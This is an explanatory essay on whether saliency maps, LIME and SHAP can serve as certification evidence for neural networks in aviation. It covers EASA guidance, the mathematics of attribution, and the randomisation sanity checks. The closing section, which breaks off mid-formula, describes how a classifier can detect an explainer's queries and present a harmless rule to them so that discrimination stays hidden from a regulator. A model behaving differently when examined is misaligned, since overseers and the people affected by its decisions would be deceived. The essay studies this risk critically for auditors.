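# Unfaithful and manipulable post-hoc explanations as certification evidence

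## Post-hoc explanations and what a certifier needs from evidence

Post-hoc explanations are accounts of a trained model's output that a separate method produces afterwards, without changing the model. Most are attributions, which give each input feature or pixel a number for how much it contributed to one output. For an image, software can draw the attribution as a saliency map, a picture that highlights the pixels with the largest numbers. LIME and SHAP are among the best-known methods. LIME fits a simple linear model to the complex model's outputs on altered copies of an input. SHAP divides a prediction among the features using a rule from game theory for sharing a payoff.

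Engineers use these methods mostly to debug models, but certification is a more demanding use. An organisation seeking approval for a system (the applicant) submits evidence to an authority or independent assessor (the certifier), who decides whether the evidence supports approval. If the system contains a neural network, the applicant may want to include explanations of the network's outputs. How much weight the certifier should give these explanations depends on what the methods compute and how they fail.

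### The traceability gap

Civil aviation shows why someone might want explanations in a certification file. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer recall in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that standards such as DO-178C, which covers airborne software, assume that engineers specify a system's behaviour explicitly and can trace it. One person writes a requirement, another writes the code that implements it, and tests check that the code meets the requirement. A reviewer can point to the line that triggers a landing-gear warning below a certain altitude and look up the requirement behind it. The reviewer can also find code that implements no requirement and ask why it is there.

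A neural network breaks this chain. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers it learns in training, and nobody wrote a given weight to satisfy a given requirement. Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021) write in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* that data determine what a learned component does, rather than instructions as in classical software. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) acknowledged that the behaviour of such systems may be hard to describe fully by breaking requirements down into smaller ones, as conventional development does.

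Structural coverage, which measures how much of a program the tests have run, is also uninformative for neural networks. In ordinary software, a line that no test reaches points to a missing test or to code without a purpose. But every neuron in a network takes some part in processing every input, so, as Bezzecchi and colleagues observe, a single test case can bring coverage to 100%.

A deterministic network always has a complete explanation, namely its architecture and weights, as Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024) point out in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, a joint report by EASA and the Swiss avionics company Daedalean. Anyone who has both can recompute any output, but this takes millions of operations, and a person who followed them all would still not know why the network mistook a cloud for an aircraft. By contrast, a person can understand a linear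 model with fewer than ten meaningful variables by reading it.

Regulators' main remedy is what EASA calls learning assurance, not explanations. Learning assurance has three parts: control over the data and the training process, tests on independent data, and statistical arguments about how far the measured performance carries over to new inputs. The American regulator, the FAA, has already agreed with Collins Aerospace on a means of compliance for a small network that suggests cruising altitudes to pilots. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the company's submission covered the network's design, training data and test results. The case was deliberately easy, because the function has low criticality and the pilot makes the decision. EASA concedes that learning assurance may leave the inner design of complex networks too opaque, and explanations could fill part of that gap.

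### What EASA asks of explanations

EASA gave explanations this role in Issue 2 of its concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024 as guidance for applicants. The agency counts certification authorities, along with engineers and safety investigators, among the people who need insight into a system's design. Under objective EXP-02, the applicant should "characterise the need for explainability" of each group, so far as the development and learning assurance processes depend on it. EASA adds that this need should at least support "strengthening the input-output link", the detection of bias that remains in the trained model or in the version that runs in operation, and "absence of unintended behaviours".

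Under Objective EXP-03, the applicant should "identify and document the methods" that satisfy those needs, whether the methods explain the whole model or a single output. For single outputs, EASA names local approximation (the family that includes LIME), saliency maps, and pictures of the activity inside the network.

The agency calls this list illustrative, ties it to image-processing networks and expects it to change as research advances. It does not claim that a saliency map can establish the absence of unintended behaviours. But that absence is one of the goals listed, and saliency maps are among the methods listed. Since EXP-03 calls for methods that meet the needs in EXP-02, an applicant has good reason to offer saliency maps as evidence for that goal.

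Issue 2 is guidance, not law, and the formal rules are still being developed. EASA published its first regulatory proposal on AI in November 2025 and took comments until March 2026. In September, Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the agency had not yet responded to them. EASA (2026) also released a proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, which extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and more autonomous systems. Comments on it closed on 12 August.

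A well-known experiment shows why the hope is reasonable. Ribeiro and colleagues, who devised LIME, trained a small classifier to tell dogs from wolves. Cima and colleagues recount that the classifier had learned to look for snow instead of the animal, and that an explanation of a single misclassified husky exposed this. Snow was a shortcut, a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but has no valid link to the task. A network that recognises runways by the weather in its training photographs would have the same defect, and a certifier would want to know about it.

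### How the methods compute an attribution

Given an input $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$, a model assigns a score $f(x)$ to one class, such as "helicopter". *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines an attribution method as a function that takes the model and the input and returns $d$ numbers $a_1, \dots, a_d$, one for each feature.

The crudest way to get such numbers is to cover part of the image and measure how the network's output changes. In an example from Cima and colleagues, a rectangle in the image's average colour slides over a photograph, and the network's probability for "helicopter" is 1.00, 0.99 or 0.91, depending on what, if anything, the rectangle hides. The saliency map is brightest where covering the image lowers the probability most. Most of the more refined methods use calculus or a more careful scheme for removing features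 instead of the rectangle.

A toy model helps distinguish them. Suppose that $x_1$ measures how clearly a picture shows a rotor, $x_2$ measures how clearly it shows a tail boom, and the score is $f(x) = \min(1, x_1 + x_2)$. One fully visible part is enough for a score of 1. The picture being explained shows both parts fully, so $x = (1, 1)$.

**Gradient.** The attribution is the slope of the score with respect to each feature:

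$$a_i = \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

The gradient measures how fast the score would change if a feature changed by a tiny amount. For colour images, the original method keeps only the largest absolute value among a pixel's red, green and blue channels, so the map shows where the score is sensitive but not in which direction. In the toy model both gradients are zero because the score has already reached its ceiling, and a slightly fainter rotor would not lower it.

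**Gradient times input.** Here each slope is multiplied by the feature's own value:

$$a_i = x_i \, \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

For a linear model without a constant term, this splits the score exactly into the features' contributions. For the toy model, it again gives zero twice.

**Integrated gradients.** This method needs a baseline $\hat{x}$, a reference input that stands for "feature absent", often a black image. It collects the slopes along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

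$$a_i = (x_i - \hat{x}_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(\hat{x} + t\,(x - \hat{x})\bigr)}{\partial x_i} \, dt$$

Each feature receives a share of the change in score between baseline and input, and the shares add up to $f(x) - f(\hat{x})$, a property called completeness. In the toy model with baseline $\hat{x} = (0, 0)$, both slopes are 1 along the first half of the line and 0 along the second, so rotor and tail boom get 0.5 each, and the sum is the full score of 1.

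**Guided Backpropagation.** Software computes a gradient by passing a signal backwards through the network, layer by layer. Guided Backpropagation changes the rule at each rectifier, the common unit that outputs its input $z$ if $z$ is positive and zero otherwise. If $r$ is the signal that arrives from the layer above, the unit hands down

$$r' = \begin{cases} r & \text{if } z > 0 \text{ and } r > 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

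The method keeps only the paths that push the score up, which produces sharp images. Wang and colleagues note that it therefore cannot identify features that count against the class. It also no longer computes the slope of the model's own function.

**Grad-CAM.** This method works on the last convolutional layer of an image network, where the network holds a stack of small grids $A_1, \dots, A_K$, each of which responds to some visual pattern. Grad-CAM averages the gradient over each grid to get a weight for it, then adds up the weighted grids and drops the negative values:

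$$\omega_k = \operatorname{mean}\!\left(\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial A_k}\right), \qquad \text{map} = \max\!\Bigl(0, \sum_{k=1}^{K} \omega_k A_k\Bigr)$$

The map shows only coarsely where patterns that favour the class occur. In AlexNet, an early and much-studied network, the last of these grids has 13 × 13 cells for an image 224 pixels wide, so each cell corresponds to a block about 17 pixels across.

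All five of these methods need access to the network's internals. LIME and SHAP need only its outputs, so a certifier could in principle run them on a model whose internals the applicant does not disclose.

**LIME.** LIME makes altered copies $z$ of the input, asks the model for its score on each, and looks for a simple model $g$ that minimises

$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z)\bigr)^2 + \Omega(g)$$

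The weight $\pi_x(z)$ is larger for copies closer to the original, and $\Omega(g)$ penalises complexity, for instance by allowing only a few features. The attribution consists of the coefficients of the linear model that best imitates $f$ near $x$. For images, LIME divides the picture into patches and greys some of them out, because single pixels would be too fine.

In the toy model, the picture has four possible copies: one with both parts visible, two with only one part visible, and one with neither. If all four count equally, the rotor and tail boom each get a coefficient of 0.5. If the weight halves with every part removed, each coefficient falls to one third. The model and the picture are the same in both cases, so the difference comes only from the definition of "near", which somebody has to choose.

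**SHAP.** SHAP uses the Shapley value, which game theorists devised to divide a joint payoff among players. The features are the players. Let $N$ be the set of all $d$ features and let $b^{(1)}, \dots, b^{(m)}$ be background data, a set of reference inputs. For any group $S$ of features, $v(S)$ is the average score when the features in $S$ keep their values from $x$ and all the others take theirs from the background:

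$$v(S) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} f\bigl(x_S, b^{(j)}_{N \setminus S}\bigr)$$

$$a_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The attribution is the change in score when feature $i$ switches from its background values to its actual value, averaged over all orders in which the features could switch. With 20 features there are more than a million groups $S$, so practical versions of SHAP usually sample groups or use the model's structure.

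With the single background input $(0, 0)$, SHAP gives rotor and tail boom 0.5 each, like integrated gradients. If the background is instead $(0, 1)$, a picture in which the tail boom is already visible, both attributions drop to zero because the score is already 1 at the background. Integrated gradients also gives zero for both if $(0, 1)$ is its baseline. An attribution is incomplete without its baseline because both methods explain the score relative to that baseline.

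LIME and SHAP also both query the model on off-distribution inputs, which would not occur in use, such as photographs with grey patches or a row of sensor readings that combines the altitude of one flight with the airspeed of another. The explanation depends on how the model behaves on these inputs, which matters a good deal when someone wants to manipulate the explanation.

### Faithful and plausible

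An explanation is faithful if it reflects what the model computes, and plausible if it looks right to a person. The two are easy to confuse because people hope for both, but neither implies the other. The snow explanation was faithful but implausible to anyone who expected the classifier to rely on the animals. If a network recognises helicopters by the blur of the sky around them, a saliency map that neatly outlines the fuselage is plausible but unfaithful. This is the worst case for a certifier, who would see nothing in the map that gives a reason to check further.

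An expert can easily judge plausibility by looking at the map. Faithfulness is much harder to check because there is usually no correct attribution to compare with. In their review, Wang and colleagues describe the problem as underdetermined. There are $d$ unknown numbers and one prediction, so infinitely many attributions would fit. Researchers narrow the choice with axioms such as completeness, but Wang and colleagues warn that satisfying the axioms may not be enough to make an explanation meaningful. The obvious test is to remove the features that the map marks as important and see whether the score falls, but removing them also damages the image. It is then difficult to tell whether the score fell because an important feature was missing or because the network was never trained on images with holes in them.

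LIME measures faithfulness by the weighted error of its fit. Cima and colleagues likewise use "faithful" to mean how closely a simple model matches the original. They describe a trade-off in which LIME imitates a complex model only in a small region, because a simple model can seldom imitate a complex one everywhere. A good fit there is a real finding about the complex model, but only about its answers to the altered copies, weighted as the user chose.

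### Four needs

The likelihood ratio tests whether a finding is evidence for a claim, whatever terms a regulator uses. It is the probability of the finding if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. A ratio of 1 means the finding is not evidence for or against the claim.

Suppose an applicant claims that a detector recognises helicopters without relying on the background, and offers as evidence a saliency map that highlights the helicopter. Suppose also that 90% of sound detectors would produce such a map. If 30% of detectors that do rely on the background would produce one too, the likelihood ratio is 3, and a certifier who began at even odds should move to three to one in favour of the claim. If 90% of these faulty detectors would produce one, the ratio is 1 and the certifier's odds should not change, however convincing the map looks. An applicant can estimate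 the rate for sound detectors from its own good models, but to estimate the rate for faulty ones, somebody has to build faulty models on purpose, as many of the experiments on explanations in effect do.

A certifier therefore has four needs. They come from the idea of evidence rather than from a published standard, and they are listed in the order a certifier would check them, because failing to meet an early one can make the later ones moot.

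First, the explanation has to depend on the model under certification. Some saliency methods produce much the same picture after the network's weights have been replaced with random numbers, and a picture that would have looked the same for any model has a likelihood ratio of 1 for every claim about this one. Engineers also often convert a network before installing it on an aircraft computer, and Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that differences between the training and operating environments can introduce subtle discrepancies. An explanation of the laboratory network is therefore evidence about the installed one only if the conversion preserved what the explanation describes.

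The applicant must also be unable to steer the result. The applicant trains the model, picks the explanation method, sets the baseline or background data, and selects the images for the file, whereas in most fields the party under examination does not build the measuring instrument. One worry is deliberate fraud, and assessing it requires knowing how much a determined developer could achieve. But an applicant can also steer the result without bad intent. Cima and colleagues remark that papers on a related technique, which generates images to illustrate what a network has learned, usually present the examples that are easiest to interpret. An honest engineer who does the same in a certification file makes a reassuring picture more likely whether or not the model is sound, which pushes the ratio towards 1.

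An explanation can also depend on the method used to produce it. In the toy model, the gradient assigns the rotor zero and integrated gradients assign it one half. Neither number is a mistake, because the gradient describes a tiny change to the picture, while integrated gradients describe the whole path from an empty picture to this one. A certifier who asks whether the detector uses the rotor could therefore conclude "no" or "yes", depending on which number is in the file. If the conclusion changes with the method and nobody can give a reason to prefer one method for the claim at hand, the certifier learns more from the file about the applicant's choice than about the detector. Agreement among several methods with different weaknesses is better evidence, provided that they don't agree merely because they share a flaw.

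Finally, the explanation has to support conclusions about inputs beyond the one explained. Each of the methods above explains a single output, but certification concerns all the inputs the system will meet in service. The gap is widest for the goal that EASA calls absence of unintended behaviours, because a claim of absence covers every case. One image of a husky in the snow was enough to reveal a shortcut, but a map highlighting the face of a husky on grass would not have shown that the classifier ignores snow when it is present. Cima and colleagues caution that saliency maps can foster false confidence, perhaps partly because viewers readily infer from a single map that the model generally relies on the animal. To justify that inference, the applicant needs a further argument, for instance about how the explained images were sampled and how similarly the model behaves on the images between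 them.

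## Saliency maps that stay the same when the weights are randomised

A certifier can test whether a saliency map depends on the model under certification by replacing the network's weights with random numbers, computing the map again and checking whether it changes.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues introduced this test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), along with one that scrambles the training labels. Researchers now use the weight test routinely, and *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists it among the established metrics.

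### The two tests

For the parameter test, Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with new ones drawn from a truncated normal distribution. In the cascading version, they started with the layer that produces the class scores and worked down towards the input, randomising one more layer at each step. In the independent version, they randomised a single layer and left the others as trained, which shows how much a map depends on that layer.

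The experiments on ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs, randomised the classifier Inception v3 in 17 phases. Other experiments used smaller networks trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing). Drawing the random weights from a uniform distribution gave the same results.

At each step they measured how similar the new map was to the original. They used Spearman rank correlation, which checks whether two maps put the pixels in the same order, once with signed attributions and once with absolute values. For ImageNet they added two measures suited to photographs. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small windows, and the HOG measure compares edge directions. To calibrate the measures, they compared real maps of 50 ImageNet images with pure noise, and the average score on every measure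 was within 0.005 of zero.

The label test changes what the network learns instead of randomising its weights. Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels, so that a picture of a 7 might carry the label 2, and trained a network until it got more than 95% of the shuffled labels right. The network could only do this by memorising the labels, and it did no better than chance on new images. A map that explains what a network has learned should differ between this network and one trained on the true labels.

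### Which methods passed

The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed the randomisation test. The gradient map changes strongly as the randomisation cascades down the network. SmoothGrad, which averages gradient maps over noisy copies of the input, also changes, but the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes that its map ends up as a noisy edge detector rather than complete noise.

Guided Backpropagation failed the test because its maps still showed sharp outlines of the object after the weights of the classifying layers were randomised. Guided Grad-CAM failed too, because it multiplies the Grad-CAM map by the Guided Backpropagation map, pixel by pixel. Adebayo and colleagues compared the Guided Backpropagation map of a trained network that estimates a child's age from an X-ray with the map of a network with completely random weights. The two maps were virtually indistinguishable,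 so a radiologist who approved the first for highlighting the right bones would have approved the second as well.

Integrated gradients and gradient times input pass this test only if the engineer keeps the signs when comparing maps. Their maps look almost the same after the weights are randomised. In the example that *Trustworthy Machine Learning* discusses, the outline of a bird remains visible in the gradient-times-input map at every stage of the randomisation. But pixels that counted in favour of the class now count for or against it more or less at random, so a comparison that keeps the signs finds little similarity.

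Adebayo and colleagues interpreted the failures by comparing the saliency maps to the output of an edge detector, a classical image-processing tool that marks sharp changes in brightness. An edge detector uses no model or training data, yet its output closely resembled some of the saliency maps. That output also looks like a good explanation, because the edges in a photograph of a bird mostly outline the bird, so a viewer who hopes that the network responds to the bird will take them as confirmation.

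Even an untrained convolutional network can produce edges in a saliency map. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network with one random 3 × 3 filter, a rectifier at each position and a sum at the end. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine nearby rectifiers are active. In an evenly lit region they are all in the same state, so the gradient is constant. At an edge the pattern of active rectifiers changes, and a line appears in the map.

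### When the input shows through

A linear model with two weights shows how an explanation can be sensitive to a model's weights. Let the score be $f(x) = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$, where $x_1 = 10$ is a bright pixel and $x_2 = 1$ is a dark one, and suppose training produced the weights $(1, 3)$. The gradient with respect to the input is the weight vector itself, $(w_1, w_2) = (1, 3)$, so replacing the weights with random ones also makes the map random.

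Gradient times input gives $(w_1 x_1, w_2 x_2) = (10, 3)$, and so do integrated gradients with a black baseline, because the slope of a linear model is the same everywhere. Now draw both weights afresh from a normal distribution centred on zero. The attribution of the bright pixel is positive half the time and negative half the time, so with signs the map is as random as the weights. If the software displays only absolute values, however, the dark pixel comes out on top with probability

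$$P\bigl(|w_2| > 10\,|w_1|\bigr) = \frac{2}{\pi}\arctan\frac{1}{10} \approx 0.06$$

In the other 94% of draws, the random model's map ranks the pixels as the trained model's map does. Suppose an applicant offers such a map as evidence that training made a model rely on the bright pixel, and suppose every model trained to rely on that pixel would produce this map. The likelihood ratio against the alternative that the weights are random is then about 1.07. With the absolute gradient it would be 2, since a random model would rank the bright pixel first half of the time.

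Real images contain many such pairs of pixels, and a completely black pixel gets an attribution of zero whatever the weights are. When Adebayo and colleagues multiplied an image by random vectors instead of its gradient, the image was still visible in the result.

Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, measured the effect of the input factor by computing integrated gradients with and without it. On an Inception network, the maps without the factor looked random from the third randomised layer onwards, while the maps with it still showed the picture. SSIM was almost twice as high with the factor as without. They recommend that users compare both versions. If users drop the factor altogether, though, the attributions no longer add up to the change in score.

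### Why Guided Backpropagation redraws the image

Guided Backpropagation has no input factor and still reproduces the image. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, proved why this happens in a small random network. In their network, $N$ filters $w^{(1)}, \dots, w^{(N)}$ with random weights scan small patches of the image, rectifiers pass on the positive responses, and a last layer with random weights $V$ combines these into class scores. For a patch $y_j$, the map is, up to scale,

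$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} h(V_{ij})\; w^{(i)}\; \mathbf{1}\bigl[w^{(i)} \cdot y_j > 0\bigr]$$

The last factor selects the filters that respond to the patch. For the plain gradient, $h(V) = V$, which is negative as often as positive, so the selected filters cancel one another and leave only noise.

Guided Backpropagation discards negative signals, so $h(V) = \max(V, 0)$ and the terms don't cancel in that way. The sum becomes a weighted average of filters that all respond to $y_j$, meaning that each points more towards the patch than away from it. Their components perpendicular to $y_j$ average out, and the sum points in the direction of $y_j$, which recovers the patch. The patches together make up the image, so with enough filters, the map for every class approximates the input $x$.

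Nie and colleagues calculate that only on the order of a thousand filters are needed for an error below 0.1 when each filter has 3 × 3 × 3 weights. Larger filters would need more, so the small filters of convolutional networks are part of the reason the pictures are crisp.

In a trained network the recovery is only partial. The first layer mostly learns filters that respond to edges, so patches without edges drop out and the map looks like a cleaned-up drawing. Nie and colleagues computed maps for a photograph of a tabby cat in VGG-16, a standard image network, and found that Guided Backpropagation gave nearly the same picture for the top class as for two classes chosen at random. A certifier could therefore receive nearly the same map when asking why a detector had reported a helicopter as when asking about a runway.

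### How later layers drop out

In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) examined eight methods that send a modified signal backwards through the network. They include Guided Backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a family of rules that pass the score down layer by layer, dividing it among the units below. In seven of the eight methods, the maps did not depend on the weights of the later layers. The exception was DeepLIFT, which compares each unit's activity with its activity on a baseline input.

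Their explanation concerns what happens when a method multiplies the backward signal by one matrix after another and the matrices contain no negative numbers, as under one common LRP rule. Suppose that every layer applies

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad M^4 = \begin{pmatrix} 41 & 40 \\ 40 & 41 \end{pmatrix}$$

Two classes might start with the signals $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, which have nothing in common, but four layers further down the signals are $(41, 40)$ and $(40, 41)$. In the limit, the product of the matrices has rank one, so it turns every signal into a multiple of the same vector. The later layers, which are the ones that distinguish one class from another, then affect only the multiple, and the software removes that when it rescales the map for display.

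Sixt and colleagues also report a confirmed bug in the Guided Backpropagation maps that Adebayo and colleagues published for the early layers. The maps from fully randomised networks are therefore weaker evidence than those from networks with only the later layers randomised, although the theorem on image recovery is an independent reason to expect much the same result.

*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) objects that these accounts describe the known behaviour of such methods without predicting anything new. It proposes instead that the maps represent the input information a network uses in its decision. Even if that is right, a certifier needs to know which class the information supported, and a map that is the same for every class does not show this.

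### Whether the task is to blame

Because an MNIST image contains only a digit on an empty background, a correct saliency map highlights the digit for a trained network and may also highlight it for a random one. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that two such maps can agree even when the method is perfectly sensitive to the model. Many ImageNet photographs raise the same problem because they show one centred object.

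They describe this as confounding, since the task determines both what the network learns and which images the tester uses. Their corrected measure averages over all the tasks $t$ to which an image $x$ could belong:

$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \bigl(S(x; M_t) - S(x; M')\bigr)\, P(T = t \mid X = x)$$

Here $S$ is the map, $M_t$ the network trained on task $t$, and $M'$ a random network. If only the natural task counts, this reduces to the original test.

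Yona and Greenfeld then built tasks on which a trained network should use different parts of the image from a random one. In the simplest, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to detect the damaged images. In another, they added shapes to the digits and trained one network to identify the digit and another to identify the shape. They also placed photographs of two objects side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, where only the espresso determined the label. Guided Backpropagation and the gradient both passed on all of these tasks. In the photograph pairs, Guided Backpropagation's map highlighted only the relevant object for the trained network but covered both objects for a random one.

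This refutes the claim that Guided Backpropagation never depends on what the network has learned, but it is of limited help to an applicant because a certifier assesses a particular detector on a particular task. If the applicant's detector is used on images of single helicopters against an empty sky, and a random network produces the same maps on those images, the maps are not evidence about the detector even when they happen to be correct. An applicant would do better to explain images that contain several objects, only some of which should matter.

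The test result also depends on the type of data. Kokhlikyan and colleagues repeated the parameter test on BERT, a language model they had trained to classify sentences as positive or negative. Integrated gradients give a split result on photographs, but here they changed clearly after randomisation, with or without the input factor. The network represents each word as a long list of numbers, and the software adds up the attributions over that list to get one value per word. Positive and negative attributions largely cancel in the sum, and the list has no outlines that could show through. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applied both original tests to object detectors, which locate and name things in a picture, and the explanations of one model, EfficientDet-D0, passed. An applicant therefore can't rely on a published pass or fail for a method and has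 to run the test on its own network and images.

### Noise scores well

The test has a flaw that favours bad explanations. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, looked at how SSIM compares a patch of one map with the same patch of another. One factor in its formula is

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C}$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of the two patches, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C$ is a constant. Two patches of independent noise have a covariance of zero, which makes the factor very small. A "method" that ignored the network and returned fresh noise every time would therefore get an almost perfect score. Gradients in deep networks with rectifiers resemble noise, so some of the gradient's good performance in 2018 may come from how noisy its maps are and not from how closely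 they follow the weights.

Randomising from the top also leaves much of the network's behaviour in place. Binder and colleagues randomised everything above layer 12 of VGG-16 and found that lake surfaces and grass, which had been irrelevant to the trained network, stayed irrelevant. If the lower layers do not respond to a feature, no choice of weights above them can recover it. Strong activations also tend to remain dominant. Suppose two equally large groups of units are given random weights, and one group is at least ten times as active as the other. If the strong group's contribution is positive, the weak group's contribution exceeds it with a probability of at most about 3%. The calculation is the same as for the bright and dark pixels, with activations in place of brightness.

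Some networks have skip connections, which carry a signal around a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of such a network, ResNet-34, the class scores before and after were strongly correlated, because most of the signal had bypassed that layer. The altered network still computes much the same thing, so a faithful map of it should resemble the old one. In this case the randomisation test would rank a noisy method above a faithful one.

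The rankings also conflict with those from another kind of test. Binder and colleagues replaced the highest-ranked patches of 1,000 ImageNet images with blurred copies and measured how far the network's score fell. By this standard, Guided Backpropagation and several LRP variants clearly beat the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients, though I would not take this as a reason to dismiss their results on the randomisation test.

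Blurring the outlines of the main object will lower the score of almost any competent classifier, so a map that only traces outlines could do well on a blurring test without depending on the particular network.

Binder and colleagues do not dispute that an explanation should change when the model does. They conclude that the similarity score can show whether randomisation affects a method, but cannot rank the methods it does affect. They also call for comparisons that keep the signs. They note, citing Sundararajan and Taly, that integrated gradients pass the cascading test when the signs are kept.

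### Revised tests

*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) proposes two repairs to the test. The "smooth" version averages each map over 50 slightly noisy copies of the input before comparing maps, which removes much of the advantage of noisy methods. Gradient-based methods scored worse under this version, while Guided Backpropagation's score barely changed. The largest gap in SSIM between methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18, so noise accounts for some, but far from all, of the original differences.

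Their "efficient" version drops the comparison of maps altogether. It randomises the whole network and measures how much more disordered the map becomes:

$$q = \frac{\xi(\hat{e}) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)}$$

Here $e$ is the original map, $\hat{e}$ is the map of the random network, and $\xi$ is the entropy of the attribution values, which is low when most values are alike and high when they are spread out evenly. Randomising the full network also avoids the problem of lower layers staying intact. Guided Backpropagation ranked above the gradient and SmoothGrad under this measure, reversing the 2018 order.

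The new measures also have problems. Hedström and colleagues included random attributions as a control. These ranked lower than under the original test, but in some settings Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad or a variant of LRP ranked even lower. The researchers also checked whether each test's scores stayed stable under small disturbances and changed under large ones. All three versions of the test scored between 0.52 and 0.74 on this check, where 1 would be perfect. A certifier should not accept a ranking from any of them as a reason to prefer one method over another.

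Every method in their study changed to some degree under randomisation, so all of them passed the yes-or-no test. This is hard to reconcile with the failures of 2018, and the difference lies partly in what counts as a change. For example, *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomised the last three feed-forward layers of VGG-16 and compared SplitLRP maps from before and after. The HOG similarity was about 0.99 and the rank correlation about 1.00, which would be a clear failure. SSIM was only about 0.45 to 0.56, which someone could report as a pass. An applicant who may choose the measure after seeing the results can often determine whether the method passes.

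Other recent studies vary which layers are randomised. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) re-initialises ten randomly chosen layers instead of working from the top. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) shuffles the weights from the top, from the bottom and in single layers. In one case, the map produced after shuffling a single layer still had a correlation of 0.92 with the original. The method under test uses only the model's inputs and outputs, so the map most likely stayed similar because the shuffle hardly changed the outputs. A tester should therefore report how much the model's outputs changed as well as how much the map changed.

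LIME and SHAP also work only from outputs, so they pass the parameter test easily. *Playing the network backward* (2026) fully randomised a ResNet-50 and found that its output no longer depended on which patches of the image were visible, so LIME and KernelSHAP, a sampling version of SHAP, returned maps with the same value everywhere. The paper left out SSIM because of the criticism by Binder and colleagues. LIME and KernelSHAP pass because they respond to whatever the model outputs. That includes its outputs on the altered copies of the input, and a developer can control those outputs.

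### What a pass means

An attribution method must pass to count as an explanation, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) stresses that passing is not sufficient, because a method can pass both the weight test and the label test and still be uninformative for the task at hand. Researchers sometimes overlook this. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the cascading test to the maps of a new image network and took the low similarity after randomisation to suggest that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees". Low similarity shows only that the maps depend on the weights, not that they depend on them in the right way, and noise would have scored at least as well.

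Designers can also build methods specifically to pass the randomisation test. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) makes the classes compete for each pixel, which helps existing methods to pass. This may well improve the maps, but passing is weaker evidence that a method is faithful when designers chose the method because it passes.

Sometimes a saliency map changes even though the network's function has not. Doubling all the weights leading into a rectifier, including its constant term, and halving all the weights leading out leaves the network's function unchanged, so an explanation of that function should not change either. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) uses changes of this kind to check whether decisions based on gradients with respect to the weights, such as which weights to remove, stay the same. It cites a similar result by Kindermans and colleagues,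 who added a constant to the input in a way that left the network's output unchanged and found that some saliency maps changed anyway. A certifier could ask for both this kind of check and weight randomisation, since a good explanation should change when, and only when, the function does.

The larger limitation is the use of a random network as the comparison. The parameter test shows whether a faulty model would produce the same reassuring map, but only for one kind of fault, a network that has learned nothing. The label test adds a network that has only memorised. An applicant's detector with high accuracy on independent data is neither. The certifier is worried about a detector that does well in tests because it relies on the sky behind the helicopter, and that detector's weights are as far from random as those of a sound one. A saliency method could pass both tests and still draw the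 same outline of the fuselage for both detectors.

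## How a classifier can be built to deceive LIME and SHAP

LIME and SHAP explain a prediction by querying the model on altered copies of the input, by default 5,000 for LIME and 500 for SHAP, according to *Rule of Thumb* (Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues, 2026). Most of these copies fall outside the distribution of real data, so a developer can change the explanation, but not the decisions about real people, by making the model treat such inputs differently.

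Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* that a classifier can be built to deceive both methods. In their scenario, a developer wants approval for a classifier that discriminates by race or gender in decisions such as bail, parole or credit. The regulator can query the classifier but cannot inspect its internals, and runs LIME or SHAP to find out which features the classifier uses.

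### A classifier with two rules

For tabular data, LIME makes its altered copies by adding random noise to the features. When Slack and colleagues plotted real defendants together with LIME's altered copies, the two groups were distributed very differently. Software can therefore often distinguish queries about real people from those generated by an explanation method.

Their deceptive classifier $e$ exploits this:

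$$e(x) = \begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if } x \in \mathcal{X}_{\text{dist}} \\ \psi(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

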